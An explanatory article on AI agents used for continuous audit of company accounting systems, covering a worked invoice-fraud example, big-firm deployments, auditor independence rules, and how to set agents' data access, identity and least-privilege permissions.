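# Continuous audit by AI agents connected to client systems: alerts, human oversight and acting before review

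## What a continuous audit agent does

A continuous audit agent is an AI system that connects to a company's accounting systems and tests transactions as they occur or soon afterwards. It reads invoices, payments and ledger entries, compares them with other records, and alerts a person when an item looks wrong. Some agents also recommend corrections, and an agent with the necessary rights can make them itself. This is a large change from traditional practice, in which auditors test a sample of transactions after the event and do not change the company's records.

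### What an audit is for

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and the shareholders and lenders who use those statements have no practical way to check them. An external auditor, a firm of accountants independent of the company, checks on their behalf. It examines the records behind the statements and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material error, meaning one large or important enough to affect users' decisions. Auditors call such an independent conclusion "assurance" and the organisation they audit the "client".

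Internal auditors work for the company, as employees or contractors, and usually report to a committee of its board. They spend much of their time on controls, the procedures a business uses to prevent or detect errors (such as a second approval for large payments). Their findings go to managers and directors who can order changes, and outsiders do not normally rely on these findings. Internal auditors can therefore work much closer to daily operations than independence rules allow external auditors to.

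According to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), wrote for the technical teams of audit firms, the purpose of an audit is to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves statements that are materially wrong. Auditors usually think of it as a product:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

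The first factor is the chance that a material error entered the statements and got past the company's own controls. The second is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. If the first is 20% and the second 10%, audit risk is 2%. Good company controls lower the first factor, but the auditor can lower only the second, by testing more or better.

### Why auditors test samples, and test them late

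Testing more items takes more time. *Audit's not-so-secret agents*, an August 2026 article in AB, a magazine published by the accountancy body ACCA, describes sampling as a compromise as old as auditing, made because nobody can check everything. The auditor checks some items and uses them to judge the rest.

Tarnside, an invented wholesaler, receives 2,000 supplier invoices every working day, worth £5,000 each on average. Ten of them are wrong. Some duplicate invoices that Tarnside has already booked, and others carry false bank details that would send the payment to a fraudster. In a year of 250 working days, Tarnside receives 500,000 invoices worth £2.5 billion, of which 2,500 are wrong. At the average value, the wrong invoices total £50,000 a day, or £12.5 million a year.

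At ten minutes each, comparing every invoice with its order and delivery note would take more than 83,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people, so the auditor draws a sample. If it consists of 60 invoices chosen at random, the chance that all 60 are in order is 0.995 to the power of 60, which is 74%. If all 60 are in order, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all invoices are wrong. Together with other tests, that may be enough for an opinion on the year's purchases as a whole, but it does little to help Tarnside's finance director recover the £50,000 a day.

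External audits also happen late. The auditor's opinion covers a completed year, and auditors run many of their tests only after the company has closed its books. They may not find a duplicate payment made in March until the following January, and then only if it is in the sample. Money sent to a fraudster's account in March will have left that account long before January.

The FRC cautions that an AI procedure may cover an entire population and yet give less conclusive results about each item than traditional testing would. An agent that checks all 500,000 of Tarnside's invoices, for example, may provide less evidence about any one of them than the auditor got from ten minutes with the delivery note. Thomas Mackenzie, the chief technology officer for US audit at the accounting firm KPMG, told Adam Zaki of CFO.com that sampling is like dropping a bucket in a river, whereas testing every item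 is like placing a filter across it, which catches everything that flows through. The comparison is fair on coverage but overstates detection, because an agent can test an item and still miss a problem with it.

### Continuous auditing and continuous monitoring

In continuous auditing, auditors, or others acting for them, run audit tests at or soon after the time of the transactions. In continuous monitoring, managers check their own transactions and controls as part of running the business. The same software can do both. If Tarnside's finance department searches for duplicate invoices every night, the search is a control that lowers the risk of misstatement. An identical search lowers detection risk if auditors run it to find what the department missed.

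The separation depends on how people behave. If Tarnside's finance department stopped searching for duplicates because the auditors' search finds them anyway, the auditors would be operating one of the company's controls, whatever the contract calls it. When they assessed how well Tarnside guards against duplicates, they would be assessing their own work.

Continuous auditing is much older than language models. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), by Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper, describes an early system developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. AT&T's internal auditors had to audit very large billing systems that left few paper records, and occasional reviews could not keep up. The system collected figures from the billing process, compared them with expected values and with one another, and raised an alarm when a figure fell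 outside its limits. One comparison might check that the number of accounts entering a billing run equals the number of bills produced plus the number of rejects. Vasarhelyi and Halper graded the alarms by seriousness, from faults in the monitoring software up to matters for senior management, and people decided how to respond.

Systems like this apply rules written in advance, and duplicate invoices at Tarnside show the limits of that approach. A rule that looks for two invoices with the same supplier, number and amount will find every exact copy among the day's 2,000 invoices in seconds, but it will miss a pair numbered INV-1047 and 1047/A. A looser rule (same supplier and same amount within 60 days) catches that pair but also wrongly flags the monthly rent. To tell the duplicate from the rent, someone has to read the invoices and perhaps an email in which the supplier explains why it issued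 the bill again. Rule-based software could make little sense of text in a form its designers had not foreseen, and it could not choose what to check next.

*Language models*, AI systems that interpret and generate text, can do that reading. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of their use across academic disciplines, says they allow continuous audits to test full populations and cross-check data in real time. Full-population testing is not entirely new. EY, another of the four largest accounting firms, acknowledges in its article *Agentic AI* that traditional analytics often covered 100% of transactions at defined points in the audit. EY sees the gain in timing and context, since agents can work through data from several sources as it becomes available and decide what to suggest next. For Tarnside, cross-checking would be the useful part, because an order, a delivery note and an email about the same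 goods rarely share a format.

### What makes the system an agent

The FRC defines agentic AI systems as ones that can "orchestrate and execute multiple components and/or tasks toward a goal" with a degree of autonomy. Given the goal of checking the day's invoices, such a system might find a price that looks high, fetch the supplier's contract without further instruction and compare the two. A language model that summarises a contract when an auditor asks does not meet the definition, because a person prompts each action and reviews it as needed. An audit agent is therefore an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues an audit goal over many steps and uses tools with some autonomy.

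In such a system, a language model typically fills the role that the FRC calls the orchestrator. It interprets the goal, draws up a programme of work, combines the results from other components and decides whether to repeat a step. Where the task is the same each time, designers can write the programme in advance and have the model manage only its execution. This makes the system less flexible but usually less risky. Much invoice checking is repetitive, so an agent for Tarnside could be useful without planning its own work. The FRC's "human in the loop" is someone who directs, authorises or reviews the system while it runs. With an agent, this person may set the goal and then step in only at control points, the defined moments for reviewing its work or authorising its next step.

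The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *A novel digital audit workforce* (2025) describes agentic systems as ones that perceive, reason, act and learn independently. The FRC's definition does not require learning. An audit firm has good reason not to let an agent learn in live use, because its behaviour could then differ from what the firm tested.

Vasarhelyi connects this work to Bell Laboratories. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence Agentic Auditing* (2024) with Marco Schreyer, Gu and Moffitt. *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) discusses equipping agents with computer-aided audit tools, the software human auditors already use to query and recalculate a client's data. The foundation it describes includes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for how AI systems and outside systems exchange inputs, outputs and information about what each system can do.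 An agent built this way can leave counting and matching to conventional software. The language model chooses which tool to run and interprets the results, so an auditor who doubts a total can run the same query again without the model.

### One invoice through five steps

Suppose Tarnside has bought packaging from the same supplier for six years. On Monday an email arrives, apparently from the supplier, asking for future payments to go to a new bank account, and a clerk updates the supplier's record. On Thursday an invoice for £5,000 arrives with the new account number.

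The agent first reads the invoice. A data connector, a component that obtains data from another system, retrieves it along with the order, the delivery note and the history of the supplier's record. This step requires permission to read Tarnside's data but not to alter it. How continuous the audit is depends on the connector's schedule. If the connector runs every few minutes, the agent sees the invoice on Thursday morning, but if it runs overnight, the agent doesn't see the invoice until Friday.

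The agent then checks the invoice against fixed rules. The invoice number is new, the quantities match the delivery note and the sums add up, but the bank account doesn't match the one used for earlier payments to the same supplier. A rule-based system would stop after reporting the mismatch, whereas the agent looks for an explanation. It finds Monday's email and notices that the sender's address differs by one letter from the one the supplier has used for six years.

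The agent then alerts someone with a message that explains the mismatch and attaches the email. The fourth step is to recommend holding the payment and ringing the supplier on the number in the old record, since the number in the email may also be false. None of the four steps changes Tarnside's ledger, supplier records or payment run.

The fifth step is to correct the problem. The agent places the payment on hold in Tarnside's system or restores the old bank details. If the invoice had been a duplicate, the agent might have reversed the second ledger entry. This is the only step in which the agent changes the company's records or processes, and the only one for which it needs write permission. That makes the boundary easier to verify than most statements about AI. If the agent's user account in the accounting system has no write permission, the agent cannot use that account to make a correction,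 regardless of the model's confidence level.

Descriptions of a product may blur this boundary. The FRC groups connectors to email, record systems and transaction systems as external action components, because all of them let an AI system act on other systems. The grouping makes sense for discussing what can go wrong technically, but someone judging an agent at a client needs to consider each connector separately. Approving a connector that can email Tarnside's accounts team is very different from approving one that can stop Tarnside's payments.

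The earlier steps do have effects, through the people who respond to them. A clerk who receives the alert will probably hold the payment whether or not the agent could have done so, and if the alert is a false alarm, an honest supplier waits for its £5,000. Fifty requests for evidence a day, at 15 minutes each, take up twelve and a half hours of staff time, which is most of the working day for two people. A request also reveals what the auditor is looking at. If the clerk who changed the bank details was working with the fraudster, an automatic message asking that clerk for the supporting email would warn the clerk that the change is being checked.

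### What the large firms had deployed by late 2026

In its article on agentic AI, EY gives the published description closest to Tarnside's agent. It describes a system that could take in a client's transactions daily, reconcile them across sub-ledgers (the detailed records, such as what the client owes each supplier, that feed the main ledger) and flag anomalies. The system could then request supporting evidence from the client's systems, pass only unresolved items to the audit team and keep a record of every action. It would therefore read, test and alert, and also request evidence without a person sending the request. EY presents the system as an example of what orchestrated agents might do, and places direct exchanges of evidence between a client's agents and an auditor's agents even further in the future.

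EY describes the agents it has put into use in more general terms. In April 2026 EY (2026) announced the global roll-out of a multi-agent framework inside EY Canvas, the platform on which 130,000 of its staff carry out some 160,000 audits. It expects the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. The platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, an average of almost nine million for each audit. This volume is good evidence of coverage but doesn't show when the entries are examined, since a client can hand over a year's entries in a single file after the year has ended. In the announcement, EY mentions neither a live connection to clients' systems nor any ability to write to them.

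KPMG began earlier and has given more detail about individual tasks. KPMG (2025) announced in April 2025 that it was deploying agents in KPMG Clara, its global audit platform. In the interview with Zaki, Mackenzie gave the example of expense testing. The agent identifies which expenses to test, takes in the supporting documents electronically, extracts the dates and amounts, runs the comparison and produces the workpaper, the auditor's record of the test. An auditor then reviews the outcome. As Mackenzie describes it, everything the agent produces stays in the auditor's own files.

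In November 2026 KPMG's US firm introduced a successor, KPMG Clara intelligence. *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the platform's agents work within the audit procedures, link client data with risk assessments and detailed testing, and let teams analyse full populations of transactions. KPMG plans to use it in all its private company audits from 2027. On its platform page, KPMG advertises "continuous analysis" by agents that document their reasoning at every step, but it doesn't specify how often fresh client data arrives, and analysis can run continuously on data that is a month old. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that KPMG has also tried agents alongside a conventional audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London.

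In June 2026, Deloitte launched a network of agents within its platform, Omnia, for nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff (Deloitte, 2026). According to *Deloitte launches AI agent network across Omnia audit* (Bacudo, 2026), the agents extract data, analyse evidence, draft documentation and reach preliminary conclusions, which professionals then review. Bacudo also mentions "real-time responses to support decision-making", which refers to how fast the agents answer, not how recent the client's data is.

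| System | Reads client systems continuously? | Can write to client records? | In use or planned, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY's daily ingestion and automatic requests | Daily, in the description | Not part of the description | Described as a possibility |
| Agents in EY Canvas | Not stated | Not stated | Roll-out from April 2026; all audit activities expected by 2028 |
| KPMG Clara intelligence | "Continuous analysis"; no live connection specified | No such ability described | Launched in the US in November 2026; all private company audits planned from 2027 |
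| Agents in Deloitte Omnia | Not stated | Not stated | Launched June 2026; roll-out under way |

AB magazine judged in August 2026 that audits with AI built in from end to end were past the pilot phase. These launches support that judgment for agents that work inside the auditor's own platform on data the client has supplied, but not for agents with a standing connection to a client's live systems. None of the three firms describes an agent that posts, reverses or holds anything in a client's records. Press releases are weak evidence on both points, because a firm may leave out technical details that its customers would not care about. Anyone assessing one of these products for a particular audit can settle both points by checking the connector's data collection schedule and the list of permissions on the agent's account, which the firm and the client should already have.

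## Whose agent it is, and what independence rules let it do

An agent's account permissions determine what it can do in a company's systems, but the rules on what it may do depend on who runs it. Suppose three copies of the same software read Tarnside's invoices. The external audit firm runs one to gather evidence for its opinion. Tarnside's internal audit department, which reports to the board's audit committee, runs another. The finance department runs the third as part of paying its bills, and auditors may later use the output. All three find that the packaging supplier's bank account has changed, and any of them could hold the £5,000 payment with write permission. The finance department's copy may do so, because holding doubtful payments is part of that department's job. If the audit firm's copy did it, the firm would be making a business decision for a client whose accounts it must judge.

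### The rules for external auditors

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes its code in the *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), and ACCA and other professional bodies apply that code to their members. Accountants in the United States follow the code of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA, 2026). Auditors of companies that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also meet Rule 2-01, the opening part of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. IESBA tells firms to follow local law where it is stricter, and auditors in the UK must also check the FRC's ethical standard.

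All these rules keep the auditor out of management. A management responsibility is a decision or task that belongs to the client's managers. IESBA's examples include authorising transactions, controlling bank accounts, deciding which of the auditor's recommendations to adopt, and taking responsibility for designing or monitoring internal controls. An audit firm may not take on any of these for any client, whatever its size. It may give advice, provided that managers make the decisions. The client must name a suitably skilled person to oversee the work, evaluate the results and accept responsibility for any action that follows, though this person need not be able to redo the work. The same requirements apply however much technology the firm uses, so it cannot argue that its agent, rather than the firm, held a payment.

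Auditors must also avoid judging their own work, because they may be too lenient about it. This risk is called the self-review threat. Under IESBA's test, a service may create the threat if its results will affect the client's accounting records, financial controls or financial statements, and the audit team will evaluate or rely on the firm's work when it audits those statements. An agent that reverses a ledger entry meets both conditions, since the reversal changes a balance on which the firm will later give an opinion.

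The consequences depend on the type of client. A public interest entity is a company with publicly traded shares, a bank, an insurer or another organisation that local rules classify as one. IESBA prohibits any service that might create a self-review threat at one of these, and accepts no safeguard. At other clients the firm may be able to reduce the threat, for example by using people outside the audit team. In this example, Tarnside is privately owned and is not a public interest entity. If it decided to list its shares, its auditor would have to end any service that the stricter rules prohibit, either before the listing or as soon as practicable afterwards.

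For companies under its authority, the SEC asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. It also prohibits certain services. An auditor may not do the client's bookkeeping, operate its information systems or take on outsourced internal audit of its accounting controls unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures. The auditor also may not perform "any decision-making, supervisory, or ongoing monitoring function for the audit client", and this prohibition has no exception.

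The AICPA comes closest to addressing continuous audit directly. It distinguishes "ongoing evaluations" from "separate evaluations". Ongoing evaluations are routine checks that run in real time within the client's business processes, while separate evaluations are carried out periodically from outside them. An auditor who performs ongoing evaluations for a client loses independence regardless of any safeguards, even if the client is a small private company. Separate evaluations generally create no significant threat to independence.

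These rules don't rule out a standing connection that only reads data. IESBA states that collecting and retaining a client's data in the course of an audit is not a management responsibility. It becomes one if the firm's copy is the only complete set of the client's records, or if the firm provides the client's back-up.

### How an alert becomes a control

*Continuous auditing*, an opinion article in *Accounting Today*, warns that year-round monitoring can blur the line between independent oversight and management's controls, "at least in perception". At Tarnside, the line could actually blur without anyone intending it.

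In January the audit firm connects its agent to Tarnside's systems, where it checks the day's invoices and tells the accounts team about any that look wrong. The team still runs a nightly search for duplicates. By March the staff have noticed that the agent finds most of the duplicates the search finds, and many that the search misses. In April a manager drops the search to save time. The audit firm has not agreed to this, and the agent works exactly as before. But Tarnside now relies on the agent's alerts alone to avoid paying the same bill twice, so the audit firm is supplying one of Tarnside's controls.

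At the year end the firm has to assess Tarnside's control against duplicates, which is now the firm's own agent. If the audit team rates the agent as weak, the team is criticising its employer's product and casting doubt on audit tests that used the same software. The team may still rate it honestly, but shareholders are supposed to get an audit judgment from someone who does not face that pressure.

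Tarnside also loses a check. Suppose eight of its ten wrong invoices a day are duplicates. The nightly search catches four of them and the agent catches six, including three that the search also catches, so together they find seven and miss one. Without the search, the agent misses two a day. Over a year, the missed duplicates rise from 250 to 500, and their value from £1.25 million to £2.5 million, even though the agent is as accurate as before. The audit risk formula also stops working as intended, because both of its factors now depend on the same agent, so the calculation counts one check twice.

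### The reply that auditors have always reported errors

Auditors have long told clients about the errors they find, and reporting weak controls does not make an auditor part of the client's control system. The IESBA code allows this even at public interest entities, where a firm may give advice on matters that arise during the audit as long as it takes on no management responsibility. The code's examples include proposing adjusting entries, recommending better controls and discussing how to resolve reconciliation problems. The AICPA likewise excludes extensions of audit work from its restrictions on internal audit services, even if the auditor tests far more than auditing standards require. On this view, an agent does what auditors already did, only sooner and more often.

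The reply is convincing about testing. A firm that checks all 500,000 of Tarnside's invoices instead of 60 has a larger sample but the same role. The reply is less convincing about alerts, because the AICPA exclusion covers procedures that the auditor applies in the audit of the financial statements. An alert that lets Tarnside stop a payment this afternoon helps Tarnside run its business, and the audit firm would have the same evidence for its opinion if it reported the error next month.

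How often the agent reports matters because IESBA lists the client's dependency on a service, including how frequently the firm provides it, among the factors that determine the level of a threat. None of the codes sets a maximum number of alerts, and timing probably matters more than the count. If the audit firm sends a monthly report on invoices that Tarnside has already paid, the accounts team still needs its own checks, but alerts that arrive before every payment run can replace those checks.

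But an auditor who noticed the false bank details on Thursday and mentioned them three weeks later would have let a fraudster take the money. A sensible compromise would be to report suspected fraud to a senior person at once and collect ordinary errors into a periodic report. The codes do not prescribe this, and a client that receives urgent warnings every week may come to depend on them too.

Dependence is harder for the audit firm to control, because it develops on the client's side. The AICPA treats independence as impaired if managers use the auditor's work as the primary basis for their own statements about internal control. Well before that point, the firm can ask what Tarnside would do if the alerts stopped for a month. The accounts team has come to rely on the agent if it would have to rebuild a search or hire someone, rather than carry on with its existing checks. Other signs usually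 include a procedures manual that names the agent or a duplicate search that nobody has run since April. A contract clause saying that management does not rely on the alerts is worth little if Tarnside waits for them before making payments.

The client must also make the decisions, and it may not be doing so even when the agent has no write permission. Tarnside could set its own payment system to hold any invoice that the audit firm's agent flags. The agent would still only send alerts, but each alert would stop a payment without anyone at Tarnside deciding to. The AICPA regards independence as impaired when an auditor performs control activities that "affect the execution of transactions", and an alert that triggers an automatic hold comes very close to that. Anyone checking such an agent therefore has to find out what the client's systems do with its alerts as well as what its account can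 do. The same failure occurs less obviously when a manager accepts every alert without reading it.

Under independence rules, an external auditor can defend using an agent that tests every day and reports to managers who run their own controls. The auditor can no longer do so once the client's staff depend on the agent's alerts to process transactions correctly, which can happen partway through an audit year.

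### One duplicate invoice

On 3 March Tarnside books invoice INV-1047 for £5,000. A week later it books 1047/A for the same goods and amount. The external auditor's agent reads both, finds an email in which the supplier explains that it reissued the bill, and classes the second invoice as a duplicate. Tarnside hasn't paid it yet, but its ledger overstates what it owes the supplier by £5,000.

The agent may report the duplicate. This is an audit finding, and a person at Tarnside decides what to do about it.

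The agent may also draft an entry to reverse the second invoice. IESBA expressly permits an auditor to propose adjusting entries as advice, even to a listed company. The AICPA also allows an auditor to propose correcting entries, but before posting one, the auditor should be satisfied that management has reviewed it and understands its effect on the financial statements. These provisions suit an auditor who proposes a few dozen entries at the year end. An agent that catches six duplicates a day would draft 1,500 reversals a year. If Tarnside's staff stopped preparing their own corrections and simply accepted the agent's, the audit firm would in effect be keeping part of the ledger, which is a bookkeeping service under any of the codes.

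The auditor's agent cannot post the entry without the client's approval. IESBA lists originating or changing journal entries among management's responsibilities, and the AICPA considers independence impaired if an auditor changes accounting records before the client approves.

Approval helps only at some clients. Because Tarnside is private, IESBA would let its auditor post entries that the client has approved, if the work is routine or mechanical and the firm deals with any remaining threat to its independence. For an automated service, the firm must consider whether the technology depends on the firm's own expertise or judgment. Matching two identical invoice numbers takes very little of either, but deciding from an email that 1047/A replaces INV-1047 takes more, so a person at Tarnside should make that decision before anything reaches the ledger. If Tarnside were listed, IESBA would prohibit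 the bookkeeping outright. The SEC would too, since its exception for work whose results won't be audited could hardly apply to the purchase ledger. Even a £5,000 entry, 0.0002% of Tarnside's yearly purchases, would be prohibited, because IESBA allows no exception for immaterial amounts where it expressly prohibits a service.

A firm might try to get the client's approval once, through a standing rule that lets the agent reverse any invoice that exactly matches another in supplier, number and amount. The AICPA wording is against this, because managers are expected to have reviewed the entries themselves, not just a rule for making them. The argument for a standing rule is stronger at a private company under the international code, since the client would have made the only real judgment when it wrote the rule. A cautious firm would not rely on that argument until a regulator had accepted it.

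Holding the payment is a decision about whether the company pays a bill, though it seems a smaller step than changing the ledger because Tarnside can release a hold in seconds. The AICPA prohibits auditors from approving vendor invoices for payment, and an agent that holds some invoices and lets others through is doing much the same thing.

If someone grants the wrong permission and the agent posts entries, the firm has breached the rules, even if unintentionally. IESBA requires the firm to stop the activity, assess how serious the breach is and discuss it promptly with the client's board or audit committee. The audit can continue only if the directors agree that the firm's remedy, such as having another firm redo the affected work, is satisfactory. A single reversal would be unlikely to end the audit, but six months of them might. Switching the agent off before the year end would not solve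 the problem, because auditors must be independent throughout the period the financial statements cover as well as during the audit.

### Agents run by internal audit or management

Internal auditors are part of the company, so the independence rules for external auditors do not limit what an internal auditor's agent can do. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has defined their work as an "independent, objective assurance and consulting activity" that improves an organisation's operations. Consulting covers recommendations, and frequent alerts are much less of a problem than for an outside auditor. The IIA replaced the framework containing this definition in 2024, so a department should check its agent's authority against the current standards.

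The IIA framework treated the internal audit department's independence within the organisation separately from each auditor's objectivity. If Tarnside's internal audit agent reversed duplicates every day, the department could still report to the audit committee as before, but it could no longer give the committee an objective view of the purchase ledger. The simplest solution is for finance to own any agent that makes corrections. If internal audit keeps the agent, someone outside internal audit should audit that part of the business.

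Companies often hire outside help with internal audit. If they hire their external auditor, the independence rules for external auditors apply. The SEC prohibits such work on accounting controls, financial systems or the financial statements, unless the results will fall outside the audit. IESBA prohibits it at public interest entities if it might create a self-review threat. For private clients, IESBA lets the firm assist if the client approves the scope and frequency of the work and decides which recommendations to adopt. The AICPA permits assistance on similar terms but prohibits ongoing evaluations. A continuous agent is therefore a poor choice for this kind of contract.

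Management's agent may alert, recommend and correct, within whatever limits managers set. Auditors treat it as one of the client's controls and have to test it like any other if they want to use its output. Managers may also have such an agent without having chosen it. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US firms that audit public companies, warns in its newsletter *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) of "invisible AI" in everyday accounting software that influences financial reporting. A list of the agents in a client's systems should include features that a software supplier added in an update.

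Independence also depends on who supplies management's agent. If the audit firm sells or licenses the software to its own client, IESBA may treat this as a service and apply the same rules as if the firm's staff did the work. The AICPA accepts some software licences, but only if the software does nothing that would impair independence if the firm did it directly. Software that performs ongoing monitoring fails that condition. An auditor may install another company's product and enter settings the client has chosen, but may not write code that changes how a financial system works. IESBA counts developing an agent with a client and licensing it to others as a close business relationship, which it permits only if the relationship is insignificant to both sides.

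A firm can sell a correcting agent to a company it does not audit, but doing so may prevent it from becoming the company's auditor later. If the company is a public interest entity, the firm would have to end the service before the audit engagement began and satisfy a reasonable outsider that the threat to its independence had gone. IESBA suggests that the threat may have gone if another firm has already audited the agent's results.

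### Changes proposed or made in 2026

In May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, announced that new guidance on auditors' conflicts of interest was coming, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Hohl also suggested that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US public companies, could revise or drop ethics rules that it adopted temporarily more than twenty years ago. The CAQ describes a three-step plan that begins with SEC staff issuing new answers to frequently asked questions. Hohl has denied that the aim is to weaken the rules. The SEC is examining them because new issues could affect auditors' objectivity, according to Ho's *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*.

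The ban on ongoing monitoring is in the rule itself, so staff answers cannot remove it. The SEC would have to amend the rule, as it did with other parts in *Qualifications of Accountants*, effective June 2021. But the staff could explain what counts as monitoring "for the audit client", which would be the most useful clarification available for continuous audit. The PCAOB may also take up the subject. In June it asked for comments on its future agenda, and the CAQ (2026) supported a project on auditor independence.

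The conflict is most direct when an auditor supplies a control and then gives a formal opinion on it. Larger US public companies must have their auditor give a separate opinion on internal control. Another proposal, made by the SEC in May, would exempt many more of them, partly by raising one size threshold from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). In a letter that the CAQ summarises, a council of audit committee members called the increase too broad and the separate opinion an important protection for investors. An exempt company's auditor would still consider controls when planning the main audit, and the monitoring ban would still apply.

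The other two codes have changed little on these points. The AICPA code, as updated through July 2026, still contains the ban on ongoing evaluations. The approved IESBA revisions that take effect from 15 December 2026 concern outside experts and sustainability reporting.

### What each arrangement permits

The table applies the rules in force to an agent that checks accounting records. "Listed" includes other public interest entities.

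| Whose agent | Alert | Recommend | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor's, listed client | Yes, for audit findings; no, if it becomes ongoing monitoring for the client | Yes, including draft entries; managers decide | No, even with approval |
| External auditor's, private client | Same limits | Same limits | Never without approval; with approval, only routine posting, and the firm must address any threat |
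| Internal audit's, run by company staff | Yes | Yes | Possible, but the department can then no longer judge those records objectively |
| Internal audit's, run by the external auditor | Listed: no. Private: periodic work only under the AICPA code | Listed: no. Private: yes, if managers decide | No |
| Management's, from an unconnected supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits that managers set |
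| Management's, from the external auditor | Listed: generally no. Private: not ongoing monitoring under the AICPA code | Same limits | No, if the agent acts without the client's approval |

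## Setting the agent's access and authority

Independence rules limit what an agent may do, but they don't affect software until someone turns them into accounts, permissions and written rules. Tarnside needs to do this for its external auditor's agent and its finance department's agent.

### List the systems and get consent

The first step is to list what the agent needs to read. To check supplier invoices, it needs the purchase ledger, orders, delivery notes, supplier records with their history, and emails from suppliers. It does not need payroll or the online banking service. The list should link each system to a test that uses it and leave out any system without one.

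Email is the hardest item, because a clerk's inbox also holds sick notes and private messages. Tarnside could ask suppliers to write to one shared address and give the agent access to only that mailbox. The agent would then miss anything a supplier sent directly to a clerk.

An external auditor also needs the client's consent. The FRC includes client data among the sources an AI tool may use, but only "if authorisation obtained". An ordinary audit contract lets the auditor inspect records on request. That is a weak basis for a permanent connection, so separate written consent is safer. It should state the systems covered, the purpose, which outside companies will process the data, how long the firm will keep it, and whether anyone may use it to train a model. Tarnside's directors can agree to this for the company's own information, but they may still have to check confidentiality clauses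 in supplier contracts. Data protection law also covers details about individuals, such as a sole trader's bank account.

Accountants owe their clients confidentiality, but an agent can breach it in new ways. If the agent uses a language model hosted by a third party, that company receives every Tarnside invoice the agent reads. If the audit firm also audits a rival wholesaler, an agent that remembers earlier work could reveal Tarnside's purchase prices to the rival. Each client therefore needs separate storage and a separate agent memory.

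An agent can also disclose information to client staff who aren't allowed to see it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. A Tarnside clerk who may see invoices but not contracts could learn a confidential discount from an alert that quotes the contract. A simple precaution is to limit each alert to information its recipient could open directly.

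### A copy of the data or the live system

The agent can read a copy of Tarnside's data or connect to the live systems. A copy is safer because nothing the agent does to it can affect the ledger or slow down a payment run. Tarnside can also leave out fields the agent does not need. But the copy is always somewhat out of date, and it may be incomplete. Tarnside should check each day's copy against the ledger, which shows 2,000 new invoices worth £10 million on an average day.

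The delay matters most for invoices that Tarnside pays quickly. Suppose it pays one in ten invoices on the day they arrive, and the same share of the wrong ones. With an overnight copy, Tarnside would pay one wrong invoice a day before the agent could see it, which adds up to £1.25 million a year. The true figure could be higher, since fraudsters often ask for urgent payment.

Live access removes most of this delay but exposes the client more. Someone who stole the agent's login could see which invoices are unpaid and which account each supplier uses, and use this to write a convincing fake email. A copy refreshed every few minutes protects the ledger from accidental changes, but it costs more to run and is almost as useful to a thief.

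An overnight copy of the client's data is usually better for the external auditor, because same-day warnings encourage the client to depend on the auditor's agent. The finance department has a stronger case for live access, because it can only hold a payment before it goes out.

### Give the agent its own identity

Companies often connect several programs through one login, called a shared service account. If Tarnside's agent shared an account with the nightly data import and a reporting tool, and a payment hold disappeared at 14:02, the log would show only the account's name. Nobody could tell which program had removed the hold, or whether an employee who knew the password had done it.

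Giving the agent a clerk's login is worse, because the log then records the agent's actions as the clerk's and the agent gets all the clerk's permissions. When an agent does act for a particular person, such as an auditor who asks it to fetch a contract, the log should identify both the agent and the person.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation should keep a register of its agents and refuse access to any agent that is not on it. This takes some administration, since two agents that each use five systems may need ten accounts, and some software suppliers charge for every account.

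Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. NIST published its draft to seek comments on a possible project and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by a co-author of the draft.

### Grant the narrowest permissions

An account should have only the access its task requires, a principle security specialists call "least privilege". The auditor's agent needs to read records but not to create, change or delete them. The finance department's agent needs the same read access, plus permission to set one field, which puts a payment on hold.

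Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, which follows a known sequence. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step. Booth and colleagues leave open how to define least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. If its permissions are too narrow, the agent will fail to resolve items it could have resolved with one more document.

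A workable approach is to give the agent too little access at first and add more when evidence shows it is needed. Willig and Schreyer describe auditors giving an agent a single well-defined tool, observing how it uses it, and then adding others. Tarnside's agent might have access only to invoices, orders and delivery notes for its first month. If 40 of the items it could not resolve that month depended on information in a supplier's email, Tarnside would have a specific reason to give it access to the shared mailbox.

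### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Accounting systems do not always offer permissions this narrow. One standard role may allow a user both to hold payments and to release them. In that case, the agent's connector can impose the limit. It stores the login for the broad role without sharing it with the agent, and offers the agent only one function, which takes an invoice number and places a hold. This protection is weaker than a limit in the accounting system itself, because a fault in the connector could expose the whole role.

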